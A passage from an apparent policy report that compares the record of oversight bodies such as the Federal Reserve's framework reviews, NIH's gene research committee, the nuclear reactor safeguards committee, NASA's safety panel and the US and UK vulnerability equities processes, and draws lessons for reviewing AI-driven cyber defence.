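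The 2020 statement replaced "deviations" from the maximum level of employment with "shortfalls". The 2019 statement gave 4.4% as the committee's median estimate of normal unemployment, according to the Federal Reserve's *Guide to changes in the 2020 Statement on Longer-Run Goals* (2020). Under the old wording, a fall in unemployment to 3.6% would be a deviation and could be a reason to raise interest rates. Under the new wording it wouldn't be a shortfall, so the committee would want another reason, such as rising inflation. Estimates of normal unemployment are uncertain, and in the 2010s unemployment had stayed below them for years without causing high inflation.

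The conditions behind the 2020 text soon ended. Inflation passed 2% in March 2021, reached 5% by October and peaked at 6.8% in June 2022. *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?* (Romer and Romer, 2024) uses the committee's statements, minutes and speeches to examine why it waited a full year after inflation passed 2% before first raising its rate.

They trace much of the delay to a promise about interest rates, which the committee made in September 2020 as a way of putting the new statement into practice. The committee said it expected to keep its rate near zero until employment had reached its maximum level and inflation had reached 2% and was on course to exceed it moderately for some time. By mid-2021 the inflation condition had been more than met. By autumn the committee expected the employment condition to be met soon, but it still waited. An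 escape clause allowed the committee to change course if risks threatened its goals, but the committee never invoked it.

Economists disagree about which edits contributed most to the inflation surge. Romer and Romer blame the greater weight on employment and the reluctance to act on forecasts. They assign little blame to the averaging rule, because by May 2021 inflation since the new text's adoption had already averaged 3.8%, so there was nothing left to make up. They also think the "shortfalls" wording mattered little, because the committee still thought employment was below its maximum. Eggertsson and Kohn, in *The inflation surge of the 2020s*, agree that the revised strategy contributed to the surge but, as Romer and Romer report, assign major roles to the averaging rule and the asymmetric treatment of employment.

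The Federal Reserve's own account is milder. Leduc and colleagues argue that nothing in the 2020 text prevented a forceful response, and that the later rate rises proved it. They also cite a staff paper which found that inflation surged in most countries, whatever their central banks' frameworks. That finding is good evidence that the statement didn't cause most of the inflation, but weaker evidence about whether it delayed the response, because the committee and other central banks could have been slow for different reasons.

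Jerome Powell, then the bank's chair, conceded more about the wording in *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review* (2025), reporting the committee's conclusion that stressing "an overly specific set of economic conditions" might have caused confusion. The committee removed the averaging rule and the word "shortfalls". The advocacy group Employ America, in *2025 framework update reaction* (2025), had argued for keeping "shortfalls", saying the word had corrected earlier policy failures and helped bring about the rapid recovery from the 2020 recession. The committee kept part of that idea, accepting in a new sentence that employment may sometimes exceed its estimated maximum without creating a risk to prices.

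The January reviews did little to fix the problem. The committee reaffirmed the 2020 statement every January, including in 2022, when inflation was above 5%. The text had no revision trigger, and the committee didn't replace it until August 2025, nearly four and a half years after inflation first passed the goal. The committee could still raise interest rates without a new text, and it raised them by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months. But in 2023 the statement still described the dangers of low inflation while the bank was fighting high inflation.

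Even so, the Federal Reserve has a good practice that AI developers could easily copy. In its guide to the 2020 changes, it marked every addition in red, struck through every deletion and answered likely questions, so readers can see that "shortfalls" is new. OpenAI published its October blueprint without such a guide. The Federal Reserve discloses less about disagreement. The committee approved the 2020 and 2025 texts unanimously, and members' doubts appear elsewhere, if at all.

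The timetable has already changed under a new chair. In January 2026 the committee reaffirmed the 2025 statement unchanged, according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee reaffirms its "Statement on Longer-Run Goals* (2026). In June, Kevin Warsh, who had succeeded Powell in May, announced five task forces on subjects including communication, data and the causes of inflation. Semafor's *The Fed's Warsh era starts with a flurry of change* reports that he wanted their proposals by the end of the year and that the 2% goal was again excluded from review. He later reserved one of the eight meetings in 2027 for strategy, with no vote on interest rates, and expects to reserve two in 2028, according to Mint's *US Fed Chair Kevin Warsh to bring major change to FOMC's 2027*. Those meetings address a weakness of the January reviews, because a committee that must make an urgent decision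 the same afternoon will seldom give much time to its strategy. The task forces show that a five-year interval doesn't stop a new leader from reopening questions after ten months.

### NIH's rules for gene research

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy it. Some worried that a bacterium carrying foreign DNA, such as a gene from a tumour virus, might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and NIH, the main US funder of medical research, set up what became the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Researchers discussed the risks at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976.

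NIH's first rules were strict. They set four levels of physical containment, from good practice in an ordinary laboratory to a sealed laboratory with airlocks. They also required biological containment, using weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside the laboratory. Researchers needed more of both when the DNA came from a riskier source. NIH banned some experiments outright, including copying the genes for powerful toxins and deliberately releasing altered organisms into the environment.

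The committee could only advise the director of NIH, but the director could enforce the rules by withdrawing funding from institutions that broke them. Local biosafety committees handled most individual experiments. Companies without NIH money didn't have to follow the guidelines, although many did so voluntarily. By contrast, a security company that adopted a strict statement of priorities would be bound by it, while its competitors could ignore it.

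Major rule changes had to go through a public process. NIH published the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and invited comments. The committee discussed it at an open meeting and voted, and then the director made a decision and published it. In 1978 the government enlarged the committee from 11 members to 25 and added more people from outside science, such as lawyers and ethicists. Before that, biologists had been writing the rules for biologists, a problem much like the one CREST has with security firms.

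NIH relaxed the rules in steps. Its own researchers Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin ran one of the most useful tests. They put DNA from a mouse virus into the standard laboratory bacterium and exposed mice to it under strict containment. They reported in 1979 that the viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. Critics replied that a test of one virus and one weakened strain of bacteria couldn't show whether every experiment was safe. But years of ordinary laboratory work had also produced no known outbreak, and specialists in infectious disease doubted that the weakened strain could become capable of causing an epidemic.

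In January 1980 NIH moved most experiments with that bacterium to the lowest level of containment. Two biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, then proposed making the guidelines voluntary. In 1982 NIH instead kept the rules compulsory for institutions it funded but replaced the outright bans with case-by-case review. NIH thus followed something close to the asymmetric rule described earlier, starting with tight limits and loosening them only after evidence, notice and debate. This history also shows that the usual fear about strict early rules, that they will become permanent, needn't come true.

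The committee handled the risks of field trials less well than those of laboratory accidents. In 1983, on its advice, NIH approved an outdoor test of bacteria altered to protect plants from frost. Opponents led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in 1984 a federal judge stopped the test because NIH hadn't properly assessed its effect on the environment. An appeals court upheld that part of the ruling the following year. NIH had built its expertise around laboratories, and its assessment didn't cover the questions an ecologist would ask. The trial may well have been safe, and a later version caused no known harm.

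By then the committee was also turning to human gene therapy, the treatment of disease by putting genes into a patient's cells. It examined individual trials in public, including the first approved gene therapy, in 1990. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, also had to approve these trials. In 1996 the director of NIH, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee because much of its work duplicated the FDA's. After protests he kept a smaller committee of 15 members, which could discuss new kinds of trial but no longer approve them.

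In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH guidelines required researchers to report serious adverse events promptly, but when NIH then asked about other trials that used the same type of virus, it learned that only 39 of 691 such events had been reported promptly. That November, Sheryl Gay Stolberg reported in the *New York Times Magazine* that the committee had approved the Pennsylvania trial after the researchers agreed to infuse the virus into the bloodstream, not directly into the liver. She wrote that the FDA later had them go back to the liver, and nobody told the committee.

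Gelsinger might have died even if the committee had kept its power of approval. The committee had approved the trial while it still had that power, and infusion through another vein might also have killed him. The case shows more clearly that a review body needs to hear when an approved plan changes and when something goes wrong. Otherwise, it may be backing a plan that is no longer being followed. For example, a review body might approve an AI agent to scan a hospital's network and never hear that engineers later allowed it to change settings.

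NIH narrowed the committee's work again after the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended in a 2013 report that the committee review only exceptional trials. In April 2019 NIH ended its review of gene therapy trials and replaced the committee with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which advises more broadly on emerging biotechnology. This was sensible because gene therapy was no longer new, the FDA was already supervising hundreds of trials, and a second review took time without adding much. But patients lost the old committee's public discussion of individual trials, because the FDA does much of its work on them in private to protect companies' secrets.

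### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The nuclear committee gained its legal standing largely because the government tried to keep one of its letters private. In 1956 a group of power companies wanted to build Fermi 1, an experimental type of reactor, on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The committee wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The Commission withheld the letter and issued a construction permit anyway. Members of Congress were furious when they found out, and in 1957 Congress wrote the committee into law and required it to publish its reports on reactor licences, except for classified material.

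In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in Fermi 1 and caused a partial meltdown, without a significant release of radiation. The accident shows that the Commission had been too confident, and that people near the plant had good reason to want to see the letter. It doesn't prove that the committee had predicted the fault, since the committee had objected more generally that too little was known about such reactors.

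The committee reviews decisions more than it reviews a single text. By law, it examines applications to build and operate power reactors, and advises on reactor hazards and proposed safety standards. It has up to 15 members, mostly part-time engineers and scientists, who serve four-year terms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975, appoints the members and may decline their advice, so the law protects their independence less than it protects the committee's existence.

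A review usually begins in a subcommittee, where the NRC's staff and the company explain the design and answer questions, mostly in public. The full committee then discusses the matter and writes a letter with its conclusions and recommendations. A member who disagrees can add separate comments. The NRC's senior manager, the Executive Director for Operations, replies in writing, usually taking each recommendation in turn and saying what the staff will do or why they won't act on it.

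The committee goes beyond most descriptions of a duty to reply by considering the answer at a later meeting and recording whether it is satisfied. If it isn't, it can write again. Suppose a security company's review body asks for a limit on how many hospital servers an AI tool may isolate in an hour, and management replies that it "takes the point seriously". That would meet a simple duty to reply. Under the NRC's practice, the reviewers would also record that management hadn't addressed the request, and a hospital could read that record before renewing its contract.

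NuScale's small reactor is a recent example of the committee's influence. The design uses boron dissolved in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. In 2020 the committee pressed the question of whether water in part of the reactor could lose its boron after certain faults, which might let the reaction restart. NuScale added holes to an internal structure so that the water would mix better. The change wasn't due to the committee alone, because the NRC's staff had also been working on the problem. But the committee's questions came from people who hadn't already spent years on the application.

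Three Mile Island, the worst accident at a US commercial reactor, showed the limits of such questions. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Pennsylvania plant and cooling water escaped. Instruments led the operators to think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. In 1977 Jesse Ebersole, a member of the committee, had asked about such misleading water levels while reviewing another plant. An NRC engineer wrote a memo about the issue in early 1978, but nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

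The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, wanted a stronger committee with more staff of its own. It recommended giving the committee the right to raise any safety issue in a licensing case and to require a formal response. It also thought the committee should no longer have to review every licence application.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The same order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on applications for new reactors. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the committee still exists and must still carry out the reviews required by law, but it has much less room to choose additional subjects.

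Supporters of the limits have a reasonable case. The NRC employs its own specialists, who examine an application in far more detail than a part-time committee can. If a company applies to build the sixth copy of an approved reactor, another general review will probably find little, while delay keeps older and dirtier power stations running. Companies also spend money preparing for each meeting. A 15-member committee does more good by spending a month on an unfamiliar cooling system than on paperwork it has already seen five times.

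The first objection is to the word "novel". Three Mile Island had a familiar type of reactor, and its accident began with an ordinary valve. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that had been running since the 1970s, found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid. A committee that looked only at new designs would have had little reason to study either problem. The second objection is that the order puts the NRC's staff under pressure to approve reactors quickly, which is when an independent check on their work is most valuable.

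The effect of the limits depends largely on who decides what is noteworthy. If the committee decides, it can still pursue a small problem that bothers it, and the limits are close to what Kemeny's commission wanted. If the decision belongs to the NRC's managers, they can steer the committee away from an awkward question without ever rejecting its advice. The staff cuts are harder to defend on the commission's reasoning, because it wanted the committee to do less routine review and more analysis of its own. A review body for AI-driven defence could be told to concentrate on important changes to the statement, but it should be able to add items to its own agenda.

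### NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

On 27 January 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts during a launch pad test. Later that year Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, through a law worded much like the reactor committee's. The panel reviews NASA's safety studies and mission plans, and advises on hazards and on whether safety standards are good enough, but it can't stop a launch. NASA's administrator appoints its members, of whom there can be up to nine, with no more than four from NASA.

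The panel's members visit NASA's centres and contractors and question managers and engineers. In recent years they have held about four public meetings a year, and they also write an annual report. NASA replies to formal recommendations, and the panel tracks which ones are still open. This is faster than most of the Federal Reserve's procedure, and it lets the panel return to a problem while engineers can still act on it.

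The panel's warnings about the space shuttle were serious but general. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently stepped down as chair, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so worried about shuttle safety. NASA was postponing improvements to the shuttle and repairs to its ground equipment, even though it expected to fly the shuttle for many more years. Blomberg feared that safety margins would shrink gradually and that nobody would know when they had become too small. He said that his concern wasn't about the next flight.

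Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Foam had broken off on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. The accident investigators also blamed schedule pressure, tight budgets and a weak safety organisation, which were much closer to the panel's warnings. But the panel hadn't singled out foam, and a manager who accepted everything Blomberg said in April still wouldn't have known which flight to delay.

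A general warning can be correct and still change nothing, because it doesn't specify when to act. The panel could have asked NASA to set a measurable limit beforehand, such as a number of postponed safety improvements or an amount of unexplained foam damage, at which flights would stop for a review. Similarly, a security company that warns its engineers have too much to check could add a revision trigger, such as accepting no new clients if more than 50 AI-written patches have waited over a week for a human check.

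Two days after the accident, the *New York Times* reported that NASA had also removed two consultants and five of the panel's nine members after the panel warned about the shuttle. Some of those who left thought that NASA wanted to silence them, but NASA said that it had changed the panel's charter to bring in new people. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, which is a drawback of letting an organisation choose and replace its own reviewers. Fixed terms would have removed most of that uncertainty.

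In September 2003 all nine members of the panel resigned, weeks after the investigators published their report. The investigation and members of Congress had criticised the panel as ineffective, and its members said they wanted to leave NASA free to renew it. NASA appointed a new panel within two months. In 2005 Congress strengthened the panel by requiring it to report every year to Congress as well as to the administrator. The resignations got attention, but they also removed the people who knew most about what NASA had been told. If a body's members want to protest without losing all that knowledge, half might resign while the rest stay and publish their objections.

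The renewed panel has made good use of its public meetings. In February 2020 a member, Paul Hill, disclosed a second serious software error from the first, uncrewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, which NASA and Boeing hadn't yet made public. Engineers had found and fixed the error during the flight. If they hadn't, two parts of the spacecraft might have collided after separating. Boeing had to re-examine its software far more broadly, although NASA's own inquiry was already under way and would probably have led to much of that work.

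The panel is still established by law, and in April 2025 it warned that the International Space Station had entered the riskiest period of its existence because of ageing equipment and uncertain funding. The panel can make a risk public but can't provide the money to reduce it, so its influence still depends on whether NASA and Congress respond.

### What carries over to AI-driven defence

The timetables in these cases are the part least applicable to AI-driven cyber defence. NIH took from June 1976 to January 1980 to move most experiments with its standard bacterium to the lowest level of containment. At the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimated, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete would grow more than 500-fold in that time. A short trend shouldn't be expected to hold for so long, but the example shows why a developer can't wait for three and a half years of evidence.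 It would have to run small tests within weeks, much as NIH tested its assumption on mice, and expect the results to apply mainly to the current model. NASA's quarterly meetings are a better guide to how often to review priorities than the Federal Reserve's five-year reviews.

Bacteria in gene research could not exploit published guidelines, but a criminal can read a statement of priorities, find out which sector will get help last and attack it first. Reviewers of AI-driven defence therefore have a stronger reason than NIH or NASA had to keep some findings private. The law on the reactor committee offers a workable compromise, since it makes publication the default but allows exceptions.

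Some of the older bodies also had the advantage of clear measures of success. The Federal Reserve's committee had a monthly inflation figure, but it still raised interest rates a year late and took much longer to change its statement, partly because it had promised to wait for a second measure that nobody can observe directly. An AI security company has no such figure, but it can track how long clients take to fix serious flaws, how many of its tools' alarms are false and how often an agent leaves its permitted scope.

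Nuclear power and spaceflight are closer to cyber defence in this respect. A year without a meltdown is weak evidence that reactors are safe, so reviewers study small faults, failed tests and postponed repairs. The histories of the reactor committee and NASA's panel show that experts can spot such signs and that organisations can fail to act on them. They are better evidence of how advice goes unheeded than of how many lives it saves. Neither can prove that a review body reduces accidents, because no one can observe how many would have happened on the same missions or at the same reactors without one.

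The three advisory bodies judged whether an experiment, a reactor or a mission was safe enough. They didn't have to rank the people they protected either, so their experience applies most directly to the limits in a statement, such as what an AI agent may do on a client's network. The Federal Reserve is the only one of the four that publishes how it will weigh competing goals, and its 2020 text shows the risk of basing a ranking on one forecast. A statement that put hospitals first because attackers can't yet use these models would be out of date on the day a rival released its model to everyone. The company could instead give first priority to clients that provide essential services and can't run the tools themselves, and have its reviewers identify those clients every few months.

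The written reply is the easiest practice to copy because it needs no statute and little money. A company that has already accepted a duty to reply could adopt the NRC's version by letting the review body record whether each answer is good enough. The company would still need to give the body some of the protection that Congress gives the NRC and NASA, because a chief executive can abolish a voluntary committee at will. It could write the committee into its contracts with hospitals, giving them the right to leave if it closes the committee or removes a member early.

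## Case histories: government cyber security and defence

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the closest precedent for a body that weighs competing claims in cyber defence. The US government uses it to decide whether to tell a company about a flaw in its software or keep the flaw secret for spying, police work or military operations. Its officials make binding decisions but publish very little about them. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated serious incidents, published detailed reports but couldn't make anyone act on them, and the government dismissed its members in 2025. The UK Ministry of Defence and NATO have bodies that advise on AI ethics. US federal security chiefs announced a working group on AI in October 2026.

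### How the United States decides whether to disclose a flaw

Suppose an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) finds an unknown flaw in a router that both Ohio hospitals and a foreign spy agency use. If the NSA tells the manufacturer, the hospitals get a patch, but so does the spy agency. An "equity" is a government agency's stake in whether the flaw is disclosed, such as the Department of Homeland Security's interest in protecting the hospitals or the CIA's interest in reading the spy agency's messages.

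The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015) dates from 2010 but became public, in redacted form, only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for it. Pressure for openness grew in 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published a stolen NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used the tool for more than five years. Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread through the same flaw and disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts.

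The White House published a new charter that November. The National Law Review's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* (2017) attributes the release partly to allegations that attackers had exploited flaws the government was withholding. The charter gives the decision to an Equities Review Board with members from ten departments and agencies: Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy, Commerce, the CIA, the budget office and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. A White House official directs the process, and the NSA provides its secretariat.

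The board weighs four groups of questions:

- **Defence.** How widely do people use the product? How much harm could an attacker do, and how likely is one to find the flaw? Would the manufacturer fix it, and would users install the patch?
- **Intelligence, policing and military operations.** How valuable is the flaw against important targets, and is there another way to reach them?
- **Business.** How would the government's relations with industry suffer if its knowledge of the flaw came out?
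- **International relations.** How would disclosure or secrecy affect other countries' trust?

The charter favours disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in keeping it secret. That puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants secrecy. But the charter doesn't assign weights to the questions, so two boards could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same router flaw.

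If the NSA wants to keep the router flaw and Homeland Security disagrees, the case goes through these steps:

1. The NSA submits the flaw with its recommendation. The flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency with a stake has five business days to agree or object, and Homeland Security objects.
4. Experts from the agencies involved have seven business days to find a solution.
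5. If they fail, the board takes the case. It meets monthly, or sooner if the matter is urgent, and decides by majority vote when it can't reach consensus.
6. An agency that loses has five business days to contest the decision, which then goes to the National Security Council's committees.
7. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the manufacturer within seven business days where possible. If the board keeps the flaw, it must reconsider within a year.

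The fixed deadlines add up to 25 business days, or five weeks, and the wait for a monthly meeting could add another four weeks. This is much faster than any procedure at the Federal Reserve or NIH. The board can also choose an option between disclosing the flaw and keeping it secret, such as advising hospitals to change a setting without explaining why, or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

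The charter exempts flaws from board review if they are covered by agreements with foreign or private partners or involved in certain sensitive operations. Agencies report these flaws to the chair and tell the other members only how many there are. The details of the exempt categories are in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell how many flaws are exempt. An agency that accepts a confidentiality clause when it buys a hacking tool from a contractor may also be exempting the flaw from board review, the main check on the agency's secrecy.

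### What the published figures leave open

In 2015 the NSA announced that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That percentage counts every flaw equally, so an agency that disclosed 91 flaws in obscure programs and kept nine in Windows secret could report about the same figure. Manufacturers had fixed some of the remaining 9% before the NSA told them, so the agency may have kept fewer flaws secret than the figure suggests.

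Congress later required annual reports to its intelligence committees, with an unclassified part. According to the first of these figures to become public, the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023. The board had already considered ten of them in earlier years, which is fairly good evidence that the yearly reconsideration changes some decisions. But the public figures did not include the number of flaws the government kept secret, so outsiders could not calculate a disclosure rate. They also could not find out how long the ten had been withheld.

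### The British process

GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, published an outline of its Equities Process in November 2018. It uses the process to decide whether to disclose security flaws or keep them secret, starting with a preference for disclosure. Technical experts consider each flaw first, and an Equity Board with members from other agencies and departments takes the harder cases. Someone from the National Cyber Security Centre usually chairs the board, and the centre's chief executive leads a committee that oversees the process. Reviewers ask what could fix the flaw, how much intelligence work depends on it, and what risk it poses to the UK and its allies. They reconsider every decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year.

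The UK process is chaired by the chief executive of a defensive body, the National Cyber Security Centre. This is an improvement on the US arrangement, in which the agency that may most want to exploit a flaw also provides the secretariat. However, the Centre is part of GCHQ, so its chief executive isn't an outsider. The UK process also leaves out flaws in products that manufacturers no longer support. This makes some sense because no manufacturer will write a patch, but a hospital that knew of the flaw could still disconnect its old machines.

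The main difference is that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the intelligence agencies' use of their powers, also examines the equities process. The commissioner can read the secret files and report publicly on whether GCHQ follows its rules, so someone outside GCHQ can check individual decisions, although citizens still can't. In the United States, that job belongs mainly to the congressional committees, which receive reports and have many other responsibilities.

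### Whether the secrecy is justified

The best-known defence of the US process came from Rob Joyce, who led White House cyber policy when the charter appeared and had earlier run the NSA's hacking unit. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his argument that some flaws help the government act against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". Using flaws this way requires secrecy about individual cases. If the board announced that it had kept a flaw in a certain router, targets would replace the router and criminals would search it for the flaw.

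Critics mostly accept this but point out that the people who benefit from a kept flaw also judge it. Threatpost quoted Heather West of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as saying the process was "in dire need of more transparency and oversight" and welcoming the charter as significant progress. The charter lists the questions the board asks, but the answers stay secret. Publishing the number of flaws kept, grouped by age, would reveal very little to an enemy, since a count doesn't identify a product. It would help the public a good deal, because a rising number of five-year-old flaws would give Congress a reason to ask questions.

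Much of the dispute depends on how often someone else finds the same flaw. If nobody does, keeping it costs the hospitals little unless someone steals it. Two studies from 2017 gave different estimates. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND examined more than 200 exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 6% of such flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used more than 4,300 flaws, many from browsers and other heavily examined software, and estimated 15% to 20%. If *r* is the yearly chance of rediscovery and stays constant, the chance that someone finds a flaw within *t* years is

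1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*.

Over five years, the risk is about 27% at the RAND rate and 67% at the upper end of the other estimate. Theft adds to this risk, as when the Shadow Brokers obtained the NSA's Windows flaw without having to find it themselves.

AI probably makes both studies out of date. If models raised the chance of rediscovery to 20% a month, someone else would find about 93% of kept flaws within a year, often before the board first reconsidered them. The 20% is an assumption, but a rate that high would make a yearly interval harder to defend than it was in 2017. AI also makes disclosure a smaller loss for intelligence agencies, since an agency that gives up one flaw can use a model to look for another. But if defenders use the same models to close most flaws, the few that remain will become more valuable, and agencies will fight harder to keep them.

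In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue that the coming surge in AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the process. Daniel's view deserves some weight because he ran the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

The government has built a separate channel for such flaws. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) describes a clearinghouse, launched in July, that receives reports, checks them and coordinates repairs. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, the clearinghouse is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. If agencies sent the Equities Review Board 1% of 200,000 cases a year, the board would have about 167 to consider at each monthly meeting.

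Most of the clearinghouse's cases shouldn't need to go to the board, because the charter exempts flaws that researchers report for rapid disclosure. But the NSA's director and the Secretary of Defense are among the clearinghouse's members, and a researcher may reasonably wonder who else can use a report while the manufacturer works on a patch. A published rule that no agency may exploit a flaw reported to Gold Eagle would settle the question. The rule would be a fixed limit, and intelligence agencies would lose little if the flaws were going to be patched within weeks anyway.

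An AI developer that holds confirmed but unreported flaws, as Anthropic did in May, could adopt the deadlines and the presumption of disclosure. It doesn't need the flaws for spying, so it has fewer good reasons to delay reporting them. Outsiders would still want an independent person to see the list of flaws.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had inserted malicious code into an update from the software company SolarWinds and used it to enter US government networks. Herr (2024), in testimony to the Senate, traced the origin of the Cyber Safety Review Board to this breach. He argued that no private organisation could be relied on for an impartial account of such an incident, because a firm that cleans up after an attack has to think of its clients and the company that was attacked has a reputation to protect.

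President Biden ordered the Cyber Safety Review Board to be set up in May 2021, and its first members took their seats in February 2022. The board brought together officials and industry experts, and was loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. It had no power to demand documents or testimony, and only the president, the homeland security secretary or the head of CISA could choose its cases. It never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, although Biden's order had made that its first task.

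The board completed three reviews. In July 2022 it reported on a flaw in Log4j, a small piece of free software used in a vast number of products. The flaw had set off a worldwide rush to patch. In August 2023 it reported on Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers and broke into large companies using fairly simple tricks, such as taking over employees' phone numbers. In April 2024 it reported on Microsoft.

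The Microsoft case began in May 2023, when hackers linked to China used a stolen signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. They read email at more than 20 organisations, including the accounts of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years earlier. The State Department noticed the intrusion first, helped by detailed logs it paid extra for. The board concluded that the attack was preventable. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) quotes its finding that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul".

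The report's effects are easier to separate from other causes than those of most advisory work, because the dates are known. In July 2023, before the board took the case, Microsoft agreed to give more customers the detailed logs for free, so that change resulted from pressure from CISA and the publicity. TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move* presents Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative as a response to the report, but Microsoft announced the initiative in November 2023, five months before the report.

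Two changes owe more to the board. Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers got the key, then found no evidence for part of it. It corrected its account in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. In May, a month after the report, Microsoft greatly expanded its security initiative and tied part of senior executives' pay to progress. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security when it conflicts with another priority. This changed the company's ranking of priorities, and the board helped bring it about even though it was an advisory body with no legal power. Embarrassment in front of the US government, one of Microsoft's largest customers, probably substituted well for legal power here. A board could expect less from a company that sells nothing to governments.

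The strongest objection to the board was that its members could be judging their competitors. By January 2025 they included Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, and executives from Microsoft and SentinelOne. All three companies sell security products. Google's Heather Adkins was the deputy chair, but Alperovitch took her place for the review of Microsoft, Google's rival in email and cloud computing. That removed the most obvious conflict, although it depended on the board's own practice. Representative Andrew Garbarino complained to the homeland security secretary that there was "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest".

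Excluding industry altogether would deprive the board of much of its expertise. The transport board avoids this by letting the aircraft's manufacturer and the airline help establish the facts, since they know the aircraft, while keeping them out of the analysis and the conclusion about the cause. Similarly, a cyber board could take evidence from Google's engineers about how signing keys should work without letting Google's employees vote on findings about Microsoft.

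On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary ended the memberships of every advisory committee in the department. The memo cited the misuse of resources and invited members to reapply. Its breadth suggests that the government wasn't specifically targeting the Cyber Safety Review Board, but the board still lost its members. It had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a group linked to China that had broken into US telephone companies and targeted people including Trump. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that a nominee for a senior post in the department promised in February to bring the board back "at the right time".

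Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the board was still empty in mid-November 2026. Within six days that month, Microsoft's email service failed, the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide, a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking, and the NSA's classified network went down. Officials had not tied any of these failures to hackers. Senator Mark Warner thought the evidence pointed to efforts to secure systems as the cause, after AI had exposed flaws faster than organisations could absorb the repairs.

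If that explanation is right, hurried patching has become a danger in itself, which matters to anyone who ranks repairs. The organisations' accounts only partly support it. Microsoft blamed a defect introduced in July, a surge in traffic and missing capacity; the aviation agency found trouble at a site where a contractor was installing a router; and the NSA cited routine maintenance. No federal agency has published a joint analysis. The old board might not have produced one either, because none of its three reviews dealt with an accidental failure and someone would have had to assign it the case.

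Congress has two replacements to consider. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on one, the ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 17 November. Hanson explains that it would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The other, which Senator Ed Markey proposed in September, is an independent board that could compel evidence. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the new Congress.

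The Atlantic Council (2024) recommended writing the board into law a year before the dismissals, partly so that it could withstand changes in political mood. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, considers the board vital to US cyber security but thinks the Trump administration could improve on the original design. A law would protect the board's existence better than an executive order, but a board inside CISA would still share the agency's budget and leadership. The transport board's members serve fixed five-year terms, and the transport secretary has 90 days to answer its recommendations in writing. A successor with only those two features and the power to compel evidence would be much stronger than the old board.

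### The UK Ministry of Defence's ethics panel

The UK Ministry of Defence set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021, before publishing the five principles described earlier. Under its terms of reference, the panel provides "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" but has no authority to decide anything. The Permanent Secretary, the department's top official, chairs it. Members join by invitation and spend about two hours a quarter in meetings, which happen at most once a quarter unless something urgent comes up.

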